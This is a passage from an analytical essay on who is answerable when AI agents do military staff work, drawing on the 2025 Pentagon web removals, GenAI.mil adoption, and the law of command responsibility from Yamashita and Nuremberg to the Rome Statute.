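# Who Is Answerable When AI Agents Do Military Staff Work

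## AI agents in military staff work and the people around them

Armed forces have begun to give AI agents parts of their staff work, which is the planning, reporting, supply, personnel, finance and records work that supports a commander. The term as used here excludes selecting targets and operating weapons. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through other systems towards a goal without a person approving each step. When an agent orders the wrong parts, pays the wrong person or deletes a record the unit was legally required to keep, someone has to answer for it. That could be whoever built the agent, the official whose task it performed, or the person running it that day. Military law addresses a related problem through the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes a superior criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.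 Courts developed the doctrine to deal with atrocities, and most of the writing that extends it to AI concerns weapons. It is much less settled how far the doctrine helps with errors such as a mistaken supply order.

### The web removal of March 2025

An early case of automated records work went wrong in public. In late February 2025 Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, gave every part of the US Department of Defense until 5 March to take down articles, photos and videos that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). DefenseScoop (2025) reported that his memo also required them to archive the material under the department's records rules, and that the Defense Media Activity, which hosts much of the department's web content, would support the removals. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) reported that units that could not finish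 in time had orders to hide everything published during the Biden administration.

Copp and colleagues had obtained a database of more than 26,000 flagged images. It included the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. It also included photos of a dredging project, apparently because an engineer in them had the surname Gay, and a picture of Army biologists recording the weight, size and gender of fish. Some of the flagged images were still online when the story ran, so 26,000 is not the number removed. The department did take down pages on the baseball player Jackie Robinson's Army service, the Navajo Code Talkers and a Black Medal of Honor recipient, then restored them after protests. According to MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025), officials told the Associated Press that most of the deleted images were gone for good.

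The official explanation changed over two weeks. On 7 March a Defense Department social media account dismissed reports about the Enola Gay images as "fake news". On 19 March an official conceded that the Robinson page had been removed by mistake and blamed the search terms, according to ABC7's *DOD says it 'mistakenly removed' Jackie Robinson, other content from website*. A day later Parnell said in a video that important content had come down "because of the realities of AI tools and other software". In its article about the video, the department admitted that staff had archived some content wrongly but left out the remark about AI.

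It is hard to establish how much AI was involved. Officials told the Associated Press that "artificial intelligence computer commands" searched websites for dozens of keywords, and that a program then marked each match for removal by adding "DEI" to its web address. Bertrand, Britzky and Liebermann, in *Military was instructed to search keywords including ‘first’ and ‘history’*, describe units searching by hand and also using a keyword algorithm that automated much of the work. In OutKick's *Jackie Robinson Web Page Purge Due To Human Error*, a single unnamed official said that employees flagged the pages, with little oversight, and software only deleted what they had marked. That is weak evidence, but it contradicts the other accounts on the most important point here, whether a person or a program picked out the pages. All three accounts agree that keywords were used, and none describes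 software that planned its own steps, so this was probably not an AI agent in the sense used here. Parnell's reference to "AI tools" explains rather little, because a keyword list containing "gay" will catch an engineer called Gay whatever program runs it.

John Ullyot, a Pentagon spokesman who had defended the removals, was the only person who visibly lost a job. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the department was moving him to "special projects" after the uproar over Robinson. He left the department in April. Ullyot said he had decided to resign, but a senior official said the office of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had asked him to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Pentagon spokesman tied to online DEI purge was asked to resign* (2025). No official gave the removals as the reason. The press accounts don't name anyone the department disciplined for choosing the keywords,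 running the program or approving the results.

Staff deleted pages when in doubt because they feared that senior leaders could lose their posts over a single page wrongly left up, MPR News reported. One official warned a superior that the rush might break records-retention law and asked for more time, but the superior refused, according to emails that Bertrand and colleagues reviewed. An official who spoke to the American Homefront Project (2025) wondered whether some commanders were deleting too much on purpose, to make the policy look absurd. If so, outsiders could not tell which of the apparent errors were deliberate.

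### What an agent does in a headquarters

A chatbot takes a question and returns text, and a person carries out any action that follows. An agent is the same kind of model run in a loop with access to tools.

Suppose a supply section wants to keep a battalion's stock of vehicle parts above a set minimum, and a sergeant writes that goal down for an AI agent. The agent's software sends the goal to the model with a list of tools for looking up stock, searching the parts catalogue and submitting orders. The model outputs a request to look up stock. The software runs the query, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The result shows that oil filters are low, so the model requests a search for their catalogue number and then submits an order for 40. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

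Suppose a battalion needs 40 oil filters, and an AI agent orders 40 from a catalogue that lists them in boxes of twelve. The battalion gets 480. A chatbot could have made the same mistake, but a clerk would have had to type its "40" into the ordering system and might have noticed the error. The agent submits the order before anyone looks. The model may be identical in both cases, but a person decided to let the agent submit orders without stopping for approval.

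Much of what the US military calls an agent is more limited than this. Google Cloud, whose models were the first on the department's AI platform, gives examples of agents that draft read-aheads for meetings, pull action items out of team calls or write up award submissions. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's product for the same platform can help with repeated chores such as travel forms. Such work usually ends in a document for someone to read, which leaves at least a chance of catching an error, but that chance depends on how carefully people read when they have dozens of drafts to review each week.

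### GenAI.mil and the scale of use

The War Department (2025), as the present administration calls the Department of Defense, announced the launch of the GenAI.mil platform on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. ChatGPT and Grok joined in August 2026. Vincent reported that all three products are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

Use grew fast. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the department's research and engineering office, put the number of users at more than 1.2 million. He also said that staff had built 100,000 agents within about two weeks of the department's AI office starting to release them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). That is roughly 7,000 a day, and it is hard to see how any central office could have examined each one. By 12 June the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the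 number of users at 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, 2026). Two weeks later the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) said that over 1.6 million people had used the platform and had deployed "hundreds of thousands of AI agents" in its first six months.

In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users out of about 3 million personnel, and that about 500,000 of those users seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to a top defence official. A platform cannot have more users in a week than it has had in total, so one of the numbers must be out of date or count something else.

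The agent figures are even less precise. Officials have not said how many of these agents can change a record, send a message or submit an order, and how many are saved instructions for writing award citations. That breakdown would be more useful than the total for working out who is answerable when something goes wrong.

Staff are also under some pressure to use the tools. Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes Hegseth's letter introducing the platform, in which he wrote, "I expect every member of the department to log in". Glassman said that the workforce was "pressurized to use it". He also presented agents as relief for offices that had lost people to a resignation programme, including a team that used GenAI.mil to write a report to Congress. Offices that adopt agents because they are short-staffed also have fewer people to check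 the agents' work.

The work is moving closer to operational units and into classified systems. A GenAI.mil task force has been streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The War Department has signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping the workflows they take part in, Harper reported. By then, its people had deployed several hundred thousand agents.

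### How a staff acts for its commander

An AI agent in a headquarters is used in an organisation that already runs on delegated authority. The commander has legal authority over the unit, while the staff has none of its own. In a US Army division, the staff is divided into numbered sections, including G-1 for personnel, G-2 for intelligence, G-3 for operations and G-4 for logistics. A logistics officer can tell a battalion to hand over ten trucks only if the commander has delegated that decision or approved the order. Staff officers sign such orders "for the commander", and the battalion obeys them as the commander's orders.

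This arrangement comes with a maxim that every officer learns: a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. The 2017 text of Joint Publication 1, then the capstone doctrine of the US armed forces, allows commanders to delegate authority but adds that they "may not absolve themselves of the responsibility for the attainment of these missions". Army command policy makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. But the same policy has commanders assign portions of both authority and responsibility to subordinates and staff, while keeping overall responsibility themselves. The maxim is therefore slightly too simple, because subordinates and staff can take on responsibility without reducing the commander's own.

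Under this maxim, a commander who gives a task to an AI agent remains responsible for it, just as if a captain had received it. The battalion commander therefore answers for the 480 oil filters. But the maxim was always a rule about the top of the chain of command. It does not settle which staff member also answers, or for what share, and it does not apply to a company that built the agent and is outside the chain. It also assumes that whoever receives a delegated task can carry part of the responsibility for it. An agent cannot do this as a captain can, so its share has to go to somebody else.

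### Developer, mission owner and operator

There are three roles in which that somebody might stand.

The developer is whoever builds or changes the agent. This may be the company that trained the model, the integrator that connected it to military systems, or a service member who assembled an agent from a template.

The mission owner is the official or unit whose task the agent performs and who decides that it will be used.

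The operator instructs, supervises or approves the agent's work from day to day.

The department already uses "mission owner" in two ways. The Defense Innovation Unit, its office for bringing in commercial technology, published guidelines for responsible AI in 2021, under which a project team should identify the responsible mission owner at the planning stage. Bryce Goodman, who worked on the guidelines, argued that this should be a single individual, because choosing between a more accurate algorithm and a more explainable one is partly an ethical decision and someone in the chain of command has to account for it. The Defense Information Systems Agency uses the phrase in a more technical sense. In its cloud security rules, mission owners are the system owners, operators or program managers who set up and run applications on a commercial provider's cloud, and the label helps to separate their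 security responsibilities from the provider's. A signal officer who hosts the supply section's software could be its mission owner under the cloud rules and have no say in what it orders. The definition used here follows the Defense Innovation Unit's.

The roles are easier to separate in theory than in practice. In the web removal, Parnell's office set the task and the deadline, and an internal agency suggested the search terms. Whoever wrote the program is still unnamed. The operators were service members and civilians across the department. In the Marine Corps, Copp and colleagues found, only one civilian was available for the work and had identified at least 10,000 images. Even in this case, the mission owner is debatable, because Parnell decided that the removal would happen but each unit was responsible for preserving its own images.

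GenAI.mil makes it easy for one person to be developer, mission owner and operator at once. The supply sergeant with the oil filters can build the agent from a template in an afternoon, decide that the section will rely on it, and give it instructions every morning. This arrangement leaves only one person to ask about the agent, but it also removes the checks that separate roles provide. When different people hold the roles, a mission owner can refuse an agent that its developer has not tested, and an operator can complain about one that keeps getting quantities wrong.

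Supply is the task of the sergeant's captain, so in one sense the captain is the mission owner. But if the sergeant never mentioned the agent, the captain did not decide to use it. The two parts of the definition, whose task it is and who chose the agent, then describe different people. This is probably common, since users have built hundreds of thousands of their own agents.

### Answerable, responsible and liable

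People use "accountable", "responsible" and "liable" almost interchangeably, which confuses arguments about AI. The most widely used definition of accountability, given by the political scientist Mark Bovens in 2007, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Being answerable in this sense requires a particular forum, which for a staff officer might be a superior, an inspector general, a congressional committee or a court-martial.

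Liability is narrower than answerability. A liable person can face a legal penalty or an order to pay, and each kind of liability has its own conditions, such as intent or negligence. The sergeant is answerable to the captain for the oil filters in any event, but has to pay for them only if the conditions for that liability are met. Superiors may remove a commander they have lost confidence in, even if no one has found that the commander broke a rule.

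"Responsible" is the least precise of the three words. The battalion commander is responsible for the order because of the office. The sergeant may be responsible in the sense of having caused it, and perhaps also in the sense of being to blame for it. A person can be responsible in any one of these senses without the others.

The web removal produced some elements of accountability as Bovens defines it, but they were never connected. Lawmakers asked questions. Parnell explained the removal in a video to viewers who could not question him. Ullyot may have suffered a consequence, but no forum publicly judged what he had done.

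An accountability gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions for being held to account. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn would open such gaps, because neither their makers nor their users could predict or control them well enough to deserve the blame. Dennis Thompson had already named the related "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials. When many people each contribute a little to a decision, it becomes very hard to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and added the worry that people would use the computer as a scapegoat.

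The web removal fits Thompson's and Nissenbaum's accounts much better than Matthias's. A keyword search is about as predictable as software gets. Particular people chose the words, set a deadline of about a week for more than a thousand websites and turned down a request for more time. Any of them could have acted differently, and it would have been easy to frame questions for them, but there was no forum to ask those questions. An AI agent that misreads a catalogue in a way nobody foresaw comes closer to a true responsibility gap, though even then someone gave it permission to submit orders.

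The two problems need different remedies. If nobody meets the conditions for blame, the conditions have to change, or somebody has to accept responsibility in advance. If many people partly meet them, the law needs a rule for choosing among those people. Bovens lists several, including holding the organisation to account and judging each person by their own contribution. Armed forces have traditionally preferred another, which is to go up the hierarchy and start with the person in charge.

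## Command responsibility and whether it can reach software

Command responsibility turns that preference into criminal law, but it is much narrower than the maxim that a commander answers for everything the unit does. A court can convict a superior only if four things are true. The superior had effective control over subordinates, which means the material ability to prevent or punish their conduct. One of them committed a crime. The superior knew of it or should have known. And the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or have it punished.

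The judges and diplomats who worked out these conditions had human subordinates in mind, and lawyers now disagree about whether software can count as a subordinate. For most staff work, though, the bigger obstacle to applying command responsibility is that nobody has committed a crime.

### Where the conditions come from

The modern doctrine dates from the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japan's army in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War. Prosecutors before a US military commission in Manila listed 123 atrocities. Yamashita testified that he would have tried to prevent them if he had known about them, and denied giving or receiving any order to massacre Filipinos, according to *World War II Trials*. Part of the evidence against him was circumstantial. The atrocities were numerous and widespread, the killers had used strikingly similar methods, and officers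 had supervised many of the killings.

The commission sentenced Yamashita to death. In February 1946 the US Supreme Court let the sentence stand, and Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the law of war obliged a commander to take the measures within his power to control his troops. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that the charge did not allege that Yamashita had known of the crimes. The army hanged Yamashita the same month. Lawyers still argue about whether the case allowed a commander to be convicted over crimes he did not know about.

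States first put command responsibility into a treaty in 1977, in articles 86 and 87 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 87 covers what commanders must do about "members of the armed forces under their command and other persons under their control". Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, takes this phrase as a sign that the doctrine concerns relations between people. Under article 86, a subordinate's breach does not free superiors from "penal or disciplinary responsibility" if they had information that should have warned them and did not do what they feasibly could. The treaty therefore allows for consequences short of a criminal conviction.

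Article 28 of the 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), has separate rules for military and civilian superiors. A military commander is liable if he or she "should have known" of the crimes. A civilian superior who did not know is liable only if he or she "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them and the crimes concerned activities within his or her responsibility and control. If a colonel and a civilian director supervised the same kind of office in a defence ministry, the director would be harder to convict. The United States has ratified neither treaty, but *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) notes that the doctrine is also part of customary international law, which binds states that have not signed a treaty.

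### The crime itself or the neglect of a duty

Suppose soldiers kill prisoners, and their captain had heard that this was likely and did nothing. It is unclear whether the captain is guilty of the killing or of a separate wrong of failing to supervise.

The text of article 28 favours the view that a commander is responsible for the killing itself, because it makes commanders responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes. Trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the other view in 2005, in the case of the Bosnian general Sefer Halilović. They said that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act and does not share the guilt of the soldiers who committed the crime, although the gravity of that crime affects how seriously a court treats the failure.

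Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, prefer the Halilović approach because it holds people to account for what they themselves failed to do. They also point out that a failure to punish cannot have caused a crime that had already happened. This makes it awkward to read article 28 as a form of participation in the crime, because the article requires the crime to be "a result" of the commander's poor control. Even so, Spadaro reports that most scholars and judges currently think the superior is responsible for the crime itself.

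The answer affects how far the doctrine could extend. If superiors share in the guilt for a crime, some subordinate must have committed one in full. If they answer for neglect, one could argue that a harmful act by a machine is enough. Coco thinks this second reading could grow into a general duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, including where AI is involved, but that this might take a lot of legal development. Supporters of this reading tend to overlook that the Halilović judges, who acquitted him, reasoned that a commander answers for neglect because subordinates have committed crimes. Neglect without a crime would still be a matter for military discipline.

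### Staff officers at Nuremberg

Yamashita was a commander, unlike most people who work in a headquarters. Two of the later Nuremberg trials, held before American judges, dealt with what those people answer for.

In the Hostages Trial, German generals and staff officers were charged over killings in the Balkans. Harvard Law School's *Transcript for NMT 7* records that on 6 February 1948 the defence compared a staff officer to a court clerk. The defence argued that a clerk has no duty to check whether a sentence is right, and that nobody would hold the clerk responsible if it turned out to be a miscarriage of justice. On 19 February the tribunal convicted eight defendants and acquitted two, Hermann Foertsch and Kurt von Geitner, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Both had been chiefs of staff. In Foertsch's case, the judges gave weight to his lack of command authority and his attempts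 to get some unlawful orders withdrawn, and they held that merely knowing about crimes did not make him guilty of them.

Defendants in the High Command Trial, which ended that October, tried to turn those acquittals into a general rule that only the commanding general answers for crimes within a command. Their own testimony weakened this argument. The generals said that chiefs of staff had sometimes issued orders without their knowledge, while the staff officers said that a commander was solely responsible for whatever went out in his name. The judges remarked that "both contentions are subject to some scrutiny", as the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) records.

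The judges in the High Command trial accepted the Hostages acquittals as sound on their facts but refused to extend them. They said that staff officers generally have no command authority, and that a chief of staff is not responsible for a failure to exercise command properly. But a commander's idea has no effect until somebody turns it into a proper order. A staff officer who puts a criminal idea into the form of an order, or who personally sees that the order reaches the units, commits a crime. The officer is guilty of his own act, so his guilt does not depend on having subordinates. Rudolf Lehmann, who headed the armed forces' legal department, received seven years. Military Wiki describes him as responsible for elaborating the Commissar Order, under which troops were to shoot captured Soviet political officers.

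An AI agent can now do some of that drafting. Suppose a commander wants to cut prisoners' rations below what they need to survive, and a logistics officer has an agent write the supply order. Using software would not reduce the officer's liability, because the tribunal's rule covered staff officers who had others draft such an order as well as those who wrote it themselves. Sending the order to the camps would be enough to make the officer liable, even without any part in drafting it.

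Responsibility is harder to assign if nobody intended a crime, as when the commander asks for a ten per cent cut in food costs, the agent produces a schedule that starves one camp, and the officer sends it out unread. The tribunal held field commanders responsible for passing on orders from above only if the order was criminal on its face or the commander knew it was criminal. A schedule that plainly allots each prisoner 600 calories a day might meet that test, but it probably would not if a faulty conversion table hid the figure.

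However, the tribunal was lenient to officers who passed orders on because they could presume that someone higher up had already checked that the orders were legal. No one higher up has checked an agent's draft, and the officer who sends it is the first person to adopt it. The judges also said that a high commander may assume that "details entrusted to responsible subordinates will be legally executed". An agent is not a responsible subordinate, so a commander who relies on one needs some other ground for confidence, such as testing or an officer who reads the drafts. None of this makes the careless logistics officer a war criminal, but that officer can't claim to have presumed that a superior had checked the draft.

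### The case for a digital subordinate

Some lawyers would go further and treat the software as part of the chain of command. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, call AI systems "digital subordinates". Their examples are Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. Like a staff, these systems produce recommendations that officers then approve.

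Buchan and Tsagourias had already worked out the legal argument in more detail for autonomous cyber weapons, meaning software that attacks computer networks and can choose targets without further instructions. It comes down to five premises:

1. A subordinate is whoever acts within a working system of command and control, with or without a formal rank.
2. Commanders can instruct software, restrict it, monitor it and withdraw it, so software can act within such a system.
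3. Software that makes some decisions independently is still within the system, because soldiers make independent decisions too.
4. For command responsibility, a "crime" is a prohibited harmful act, whatever was or was not in the mind of whoever did it.
5. Commanders can prevent or repress harmful acts by software, for instance by correcting its code or shutting it down.

If all five hold, a commander is criminally responsible when they should have known that the software was about to commit such an act and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The argument does not require the software to be a weapon. The supply sergeant's agent, for example, takes instructions, works within limits and has an off switch.

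Spadaro argues that these powers do not make software a subordinate. Several of the signs courts look for when assessing a commander's control, such as the power to promote and discipline or a shared ideology, make sense only for people. The signs that do fit software, such as the power to direct, restrict or withdraw it, also fit a forklift or any other equipment.

Unlike a forklift, an agent chooses its own steps, but Spadaro argues that this autonomy does not make it a person, because people and tools differ in kind. She takes this from the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who wrote that legal obligations are addressed only to human beings. A captain who delegates a task to a lieutenant gives it to someone who has a legal duty to refuse a criminal order, but if the captain gives the task to an agent instead, no one else takes on that duty.

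Buchan and Tsagourias come close to conceding this. They say that a cyber weapon which departs from its instructions has not disobeyed, because it has only processed the information differently. That seems right, but if software cannot disobey, it is hard to see how it can be under orders. They also accept that command responsibility cannot arise when a "rogue" weapon pursues a goal outside the commander's framework, because the weapon is then beyond effective control. Their theory therefore does not cover the cases that worry people most.

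They offer two ways to establish the missing crime. The first is to argue that software can have the required mental state, because it can register its circumstances and be practically certain of consequences written into its code. The second, which they prefer, is to drop the mental state requirement for the subordinate. If a soldier with a severe mental illness kills civilians, the soldier may not be punishable, but a commander who could have prevented the killing still is. So, they argue, the subordinate need not be culpable.

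Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptions for people who could normally be guilty, while a machine never could be. Coco agrees that at present only legal persons who can form a guilty mind can commit crimes. Leaving out the mental state also creates a more practical problem, because many war crimes are defined by intent, such as intentionally directing an attack against civilians. An attack that killed civilians without that intent may have been lawful. In staff work, the difference between a crime and an accident depends even more on the mental state. A payment to the wrong bank account can be theft or a typing error, and the payment record may look the same in both cases.

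Spadaro's argument about punishment is less convincing. A superior cannot discipline software or hand it over for prosecution, and she concludes that a superior cannot have effective control over it, since control means being able to carry out a superior's duties. But the ICC defines effective control as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them "or" submit the matter to the authorities, which makes those duties alternatives. Buchan and Tsagourias also point out that the court explained "repress" with words such as "restrain", which could cover patching a program. They are probably right, but this does not help their case much, because anyone with access to the power switch can restrain a machine.

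Scharf and Bazzy avoid the problem of punishing an AI by directing discipline at the people behind it, arguing that such systems are not sentient and have no intent of their own. This leaves the AI a subordinate only in the sense that commanders must prepare it properly, monitor it and not trust it blindly. These duties are sensible, but commanders already have them towards equipment such as radios and trucks.

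They would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders of the layer of the system each influences. Other supporters of the idea do not go that far. Buchan and Tsagourias think that programmers inside the chain of command would hardly ever have effective control, and that those outside it would have it only in exceptional circumstances, because courts have consistently held that influence, however strong, is not control. Treating everyone who shaped an agent as its commander would also bring back the problem of many hands, which was supposed to be solved by starting with the person in charge.

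Scharf and Bazzy present their proposal as something for judges to develop. They reject strict liability, or liability without fault, because international criminal law has traditionally required a guilty mind for serious crimes. As a second route, they suggest treating people who knowingly rely on risky systems as accessories. Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the ICC convicted in 2014 for knowingly contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro. But Katanga helped other people commit crimes. The provision the court used refers to a "group of persons" acting with a common purpose, as Coco points out, and this is difficult to apply to a case where software did the harm and no group intended it.

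Spadaro's position is the stronger account of the law today. The doctrine still covers the people who use AI. If a sergeant commits a crime with the help of an agent, the sergeant is the subordinate and the agent is a tool, and the captain who knew and did nothing can be liable. The drawback is that a superior's liability depends on someone else's crime. If the agent acted so independently that the sergeant had no guilty intent, there is no crime for which the captain could be liable. Spadaro accepts that result. She would rather ensure that a person has enough control over the system to be directly responsible than convict superiors for negligence whenever they were nominally in charge.

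### Errors that are nobody's crime

Even if the ICC accepted software agents as subordinates, no court could use command responsibility to convict the battalion commander over the 480 oil filters, because ordering too many oil filters is not a crime. The same would be true if a corporal had placed the order. For staff work, this obstacle is more basic than any question about the nature of software.

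The Rome Statute covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Paying the wrong soldier, losing an evaluation or misclassifying a document is none of these. A war crime also needs a connection to an armed conflict, and much staff work takes place at home bases in peacetime. The officials who took down the pages on the Navajo Code Talkers may have broken records rules, but that is not a crime under the Statute.

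Even errors that kill people usually fall outside the doctrine. Bo (2025) explains in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that an accident with military AI is not a war crime if nobody had the required intent or knowledge. She adds that the law was written mainly to criminalise intended harm, and that when she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes involving AI-enabled targeting.

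Bo does not accept that this is inevitable. She thinks the word "mistake" often hides systemic failures, and she expects the law to move towards punishing people who fail to supervise or who take known risks. Such a change could matter a great deal for targeting, but it would not affect the oil filters, because a bad purchase is not a war crime even when it is reckless.

### When a detention list contributes to a crime

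Some staff work does fall under criminal law. Coco gives the example of an intelligence officer who oversees the development of a system that flags people by ethnic and religious profiling. The officer knows the system is biased and open to misuse but justifies it on security grounds. The government later uses the flagged data to round up and arbitrarily detain members of the group. Because people carry out the detentions, there is a complete crime committed by humans, possibly the crime against humanity of persecution.

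The officer may be guilty of aiding and abetting the crime if the system contributed substantially to it. The Rome Statute requires that the helper acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, while under customary law it may be enough to know that one is helping. An officer who knew what the data was for, but did not want the detentions to happen, might therefore be convicted under customary law and acquitted at the ICC.

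A similar case could arise in an ordinary headquarters. Suppose an army occupies a town during a war between states, and a major's section uses an AI agent to merge detention records from several units and mark each civilian for release or continued detention. The agent confuses some civilians with a wanted man who has the same family name, and marks thirty of them to be held. If nobody notices, they stay detained because of a records error, but no one has the guilty mind needed for a war crime.

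Now suppose that relatives complain, and the major confirms that the list is wrong but keeps sending it out. The officer who runs the camp knows there is no ground for holding the thirty people but holds them anyway. Unlawful confinement of civilians is a war crime in such a conflict. The camp officer has committed it, and the major has knowingly helped. A brigade commander who has effective control over both officers, learns of this and does nothing can be liable under command responsibility. The agent made the same mistake as in the first version, but here the people around it knew more, and a prosecutor could bring the case without calling the agent a subordinate.

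### Borrowing the tests without the law

Most harm that staff agents do will, like the oil filter case, involve no crime. An armed force could still borrow the questions used to judge command responsibility. An investigating officer could ask who was able to stop the agent, what those people knew and what they did about it, and a superior could use the answers to decide on a reprimand, retraining or removal from a post.

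An armed force that borrows the tests of command responsibility adopts them as policy, which is very different from applying the doctrine as law. Its power to impose consequences comes from its own regulations, and it can leave out any element that does not fit. A criminal court must find every element proved before it can convict someone of an international crime.

The best reason to borrow the tests of command responsibility is that they distinguish a commander who ignored three warnings about an agent from one who could not have known of a problem. The ordinary maxim that the commander is responsible for everything treats both alike. The judges in the High Command case recognized this difficulty. They said that a high commander cannot keep track of every administrative measure, and that a commander's authority and criminal responsibility are "by no means co-extensive". They were talking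 about crimes, but their reasoning suits a headquarters where agents take thousands of small administrative steps a day.

The fairness objection is also weaker here. It would be unjust to brand someone a war criminal because a machine behaved unpredictably, but it is less obviously unjust to reassign an officer for leaving an agent unsupervised, even though reassignment can end a career. Even Spadaro, who rejects the idea of a digital subordinate, regards the doctrine as a useful guide to what superiors must supervise. Her examples concern weapons but apply easily to staff work. Operators should understand how a system works, how it can fail and how to switch it off.

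The tests could lead an inquiry to blame the wrong people, because questions designed for a chain of command tend to lead to someone in it. Bo describes how, in some aviation accidents, investigators and courts kept focusing on the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She also warns against making the commander answerable for every gap in responsibility. If an integrator's faulty catalogue connection turned single filters into boxes, an inquiry that asks only about the sergeant, the captain and the battalion commander will blame one of them.

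Officers who think of an agent as a subordinate may start to talk as if it shared the blame, though no one can reprimand it or dock its pay. A UN group of government experts has warned against describing autonomous weapons as if they were people, and the advice seems just as good for office software. The tests still work if everyone calls the agent a tool.

Dropping the requirement of a crime creates a more serious difficulty. In the legal doctrine, that requirement keeps courts from treating every disappointing result as a failure of command. Without it, any error could start an inquiry, and frightened staff make poor decisions. During the web removal of 2025, people deleted pages they were unsure about because they feared for their leaders' jobs.

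An armed force that borrows the tests therefore needs a substitute for the crime. The obvious candidate is a breach of a specific duty that existed before the error, such as a rule on keeping records or on who may approve a purchase. If the sergeant's agent spent more than the sergeant was authorized to spend, the investigating officer has a breach to examine and can ask who could have prevented it. If the agent stayed within every limit, the battalion has only made a poor purchase, and it can return 36 of the 40 boxes and have someone fix the agent.

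## Effective control: who could have stopped the agent

If the sergeant's agent did overspend, the investigating officer can borrow the test of effective control, the material ability to prevent or punish, to work out who could have stopped it. The test suits staff work because it depends on what a person was able to do, whatever their title. But international law also uses "effective control" for a different test, which decides whether a state is responsible for the acts of people outside its government, and an officer who confuses the two will look for the wrong kind of evidence.

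### Two tests with one name

A state answers for the acts of its own officials and soldiers, even when they exceed their orders. When outsiders such as a rebel group or a private company cause the harm, a court has to decide whether the state controlled them closely enough for their acts to count as its own.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, set out its effective control test in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States over the contras, rebels whom the US had financed, trained and equipped, and wanted the court to treat the contras' abuses as American acts. The court refused, holding that even this much support was not enough unless the US had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses happened. It did hold the US responsible for its own conduct, including laying mines in Nicaraguan waters and backing the rebels.

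In 1999 appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) decided that the effective control test was too strict for organised armed groups. They were hearing the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, and some of the charges depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international. They held that it was international if Belgrade had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb army, meaning that Belgrade helped to organise or plan the army's operations as well as paying for and equipping it. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the ICJ accepted that overall control might serve to classify a conflict, but it kept the effective control test for holding a state responsible. Under that test, it found that the massacre at Srebrenica was not Serbia's act, although Serbia had broken its own duty to try to prevent it.

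Both tests came up in a single appeal in 2001, over crimes at the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. The convicted men argued that the judges should have used the Nicaragua test to decide whether the war was international, but the ICTY stood by its Tadić ruling. The judges separately had to decide who had effective control over people at the camp. Buchan and Tsagourias explain in a footnote that the state test is about control over a wrongful act, while the command test is about control over subordinates.

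The state test will rarely matter when a defence ministry runs its own AI agent. Take the thirty civilians whom an army kept in detention because its records agent had confused them with a wanted man. The officers belong to the armed forces, so the detention is the state's act whether they relied on software, a card index or memory. Nobody has to show that the ministry controlled the AI agent. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) describes state responsibility as a collective form of responsibility that covers any agent of the state, where "agent" means a person or body acting for the state, not an AI agent. The state must also have broken an international obligation, which it can do by detaining civilians without grounds in wartime but not by ordering 480 oil filters.

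The effective control test can apply again when a contractor runs the agent. A state answers for a private firm that the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as guarding prisoners, and for a firm that acts on the state's instructions. But suppose a firm's employees operate the records agent for the ministry and decide on their own to connect it to a database they bought for another client, and the agent starts flagging people because of that data. If the firm has no public authority, the ministry would probably answer for the employees' decision only if it had effective control over that part of the work. Paying the firm would not be enough. The ministry's own officers may still have broken the law by holding people because of a list they had not checked.

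In all these cases, the answerable party is a state. An inquiry into the sergeant's agent has to identify individual people, so the command cases are more useful.

### The coordinator who signed release forms

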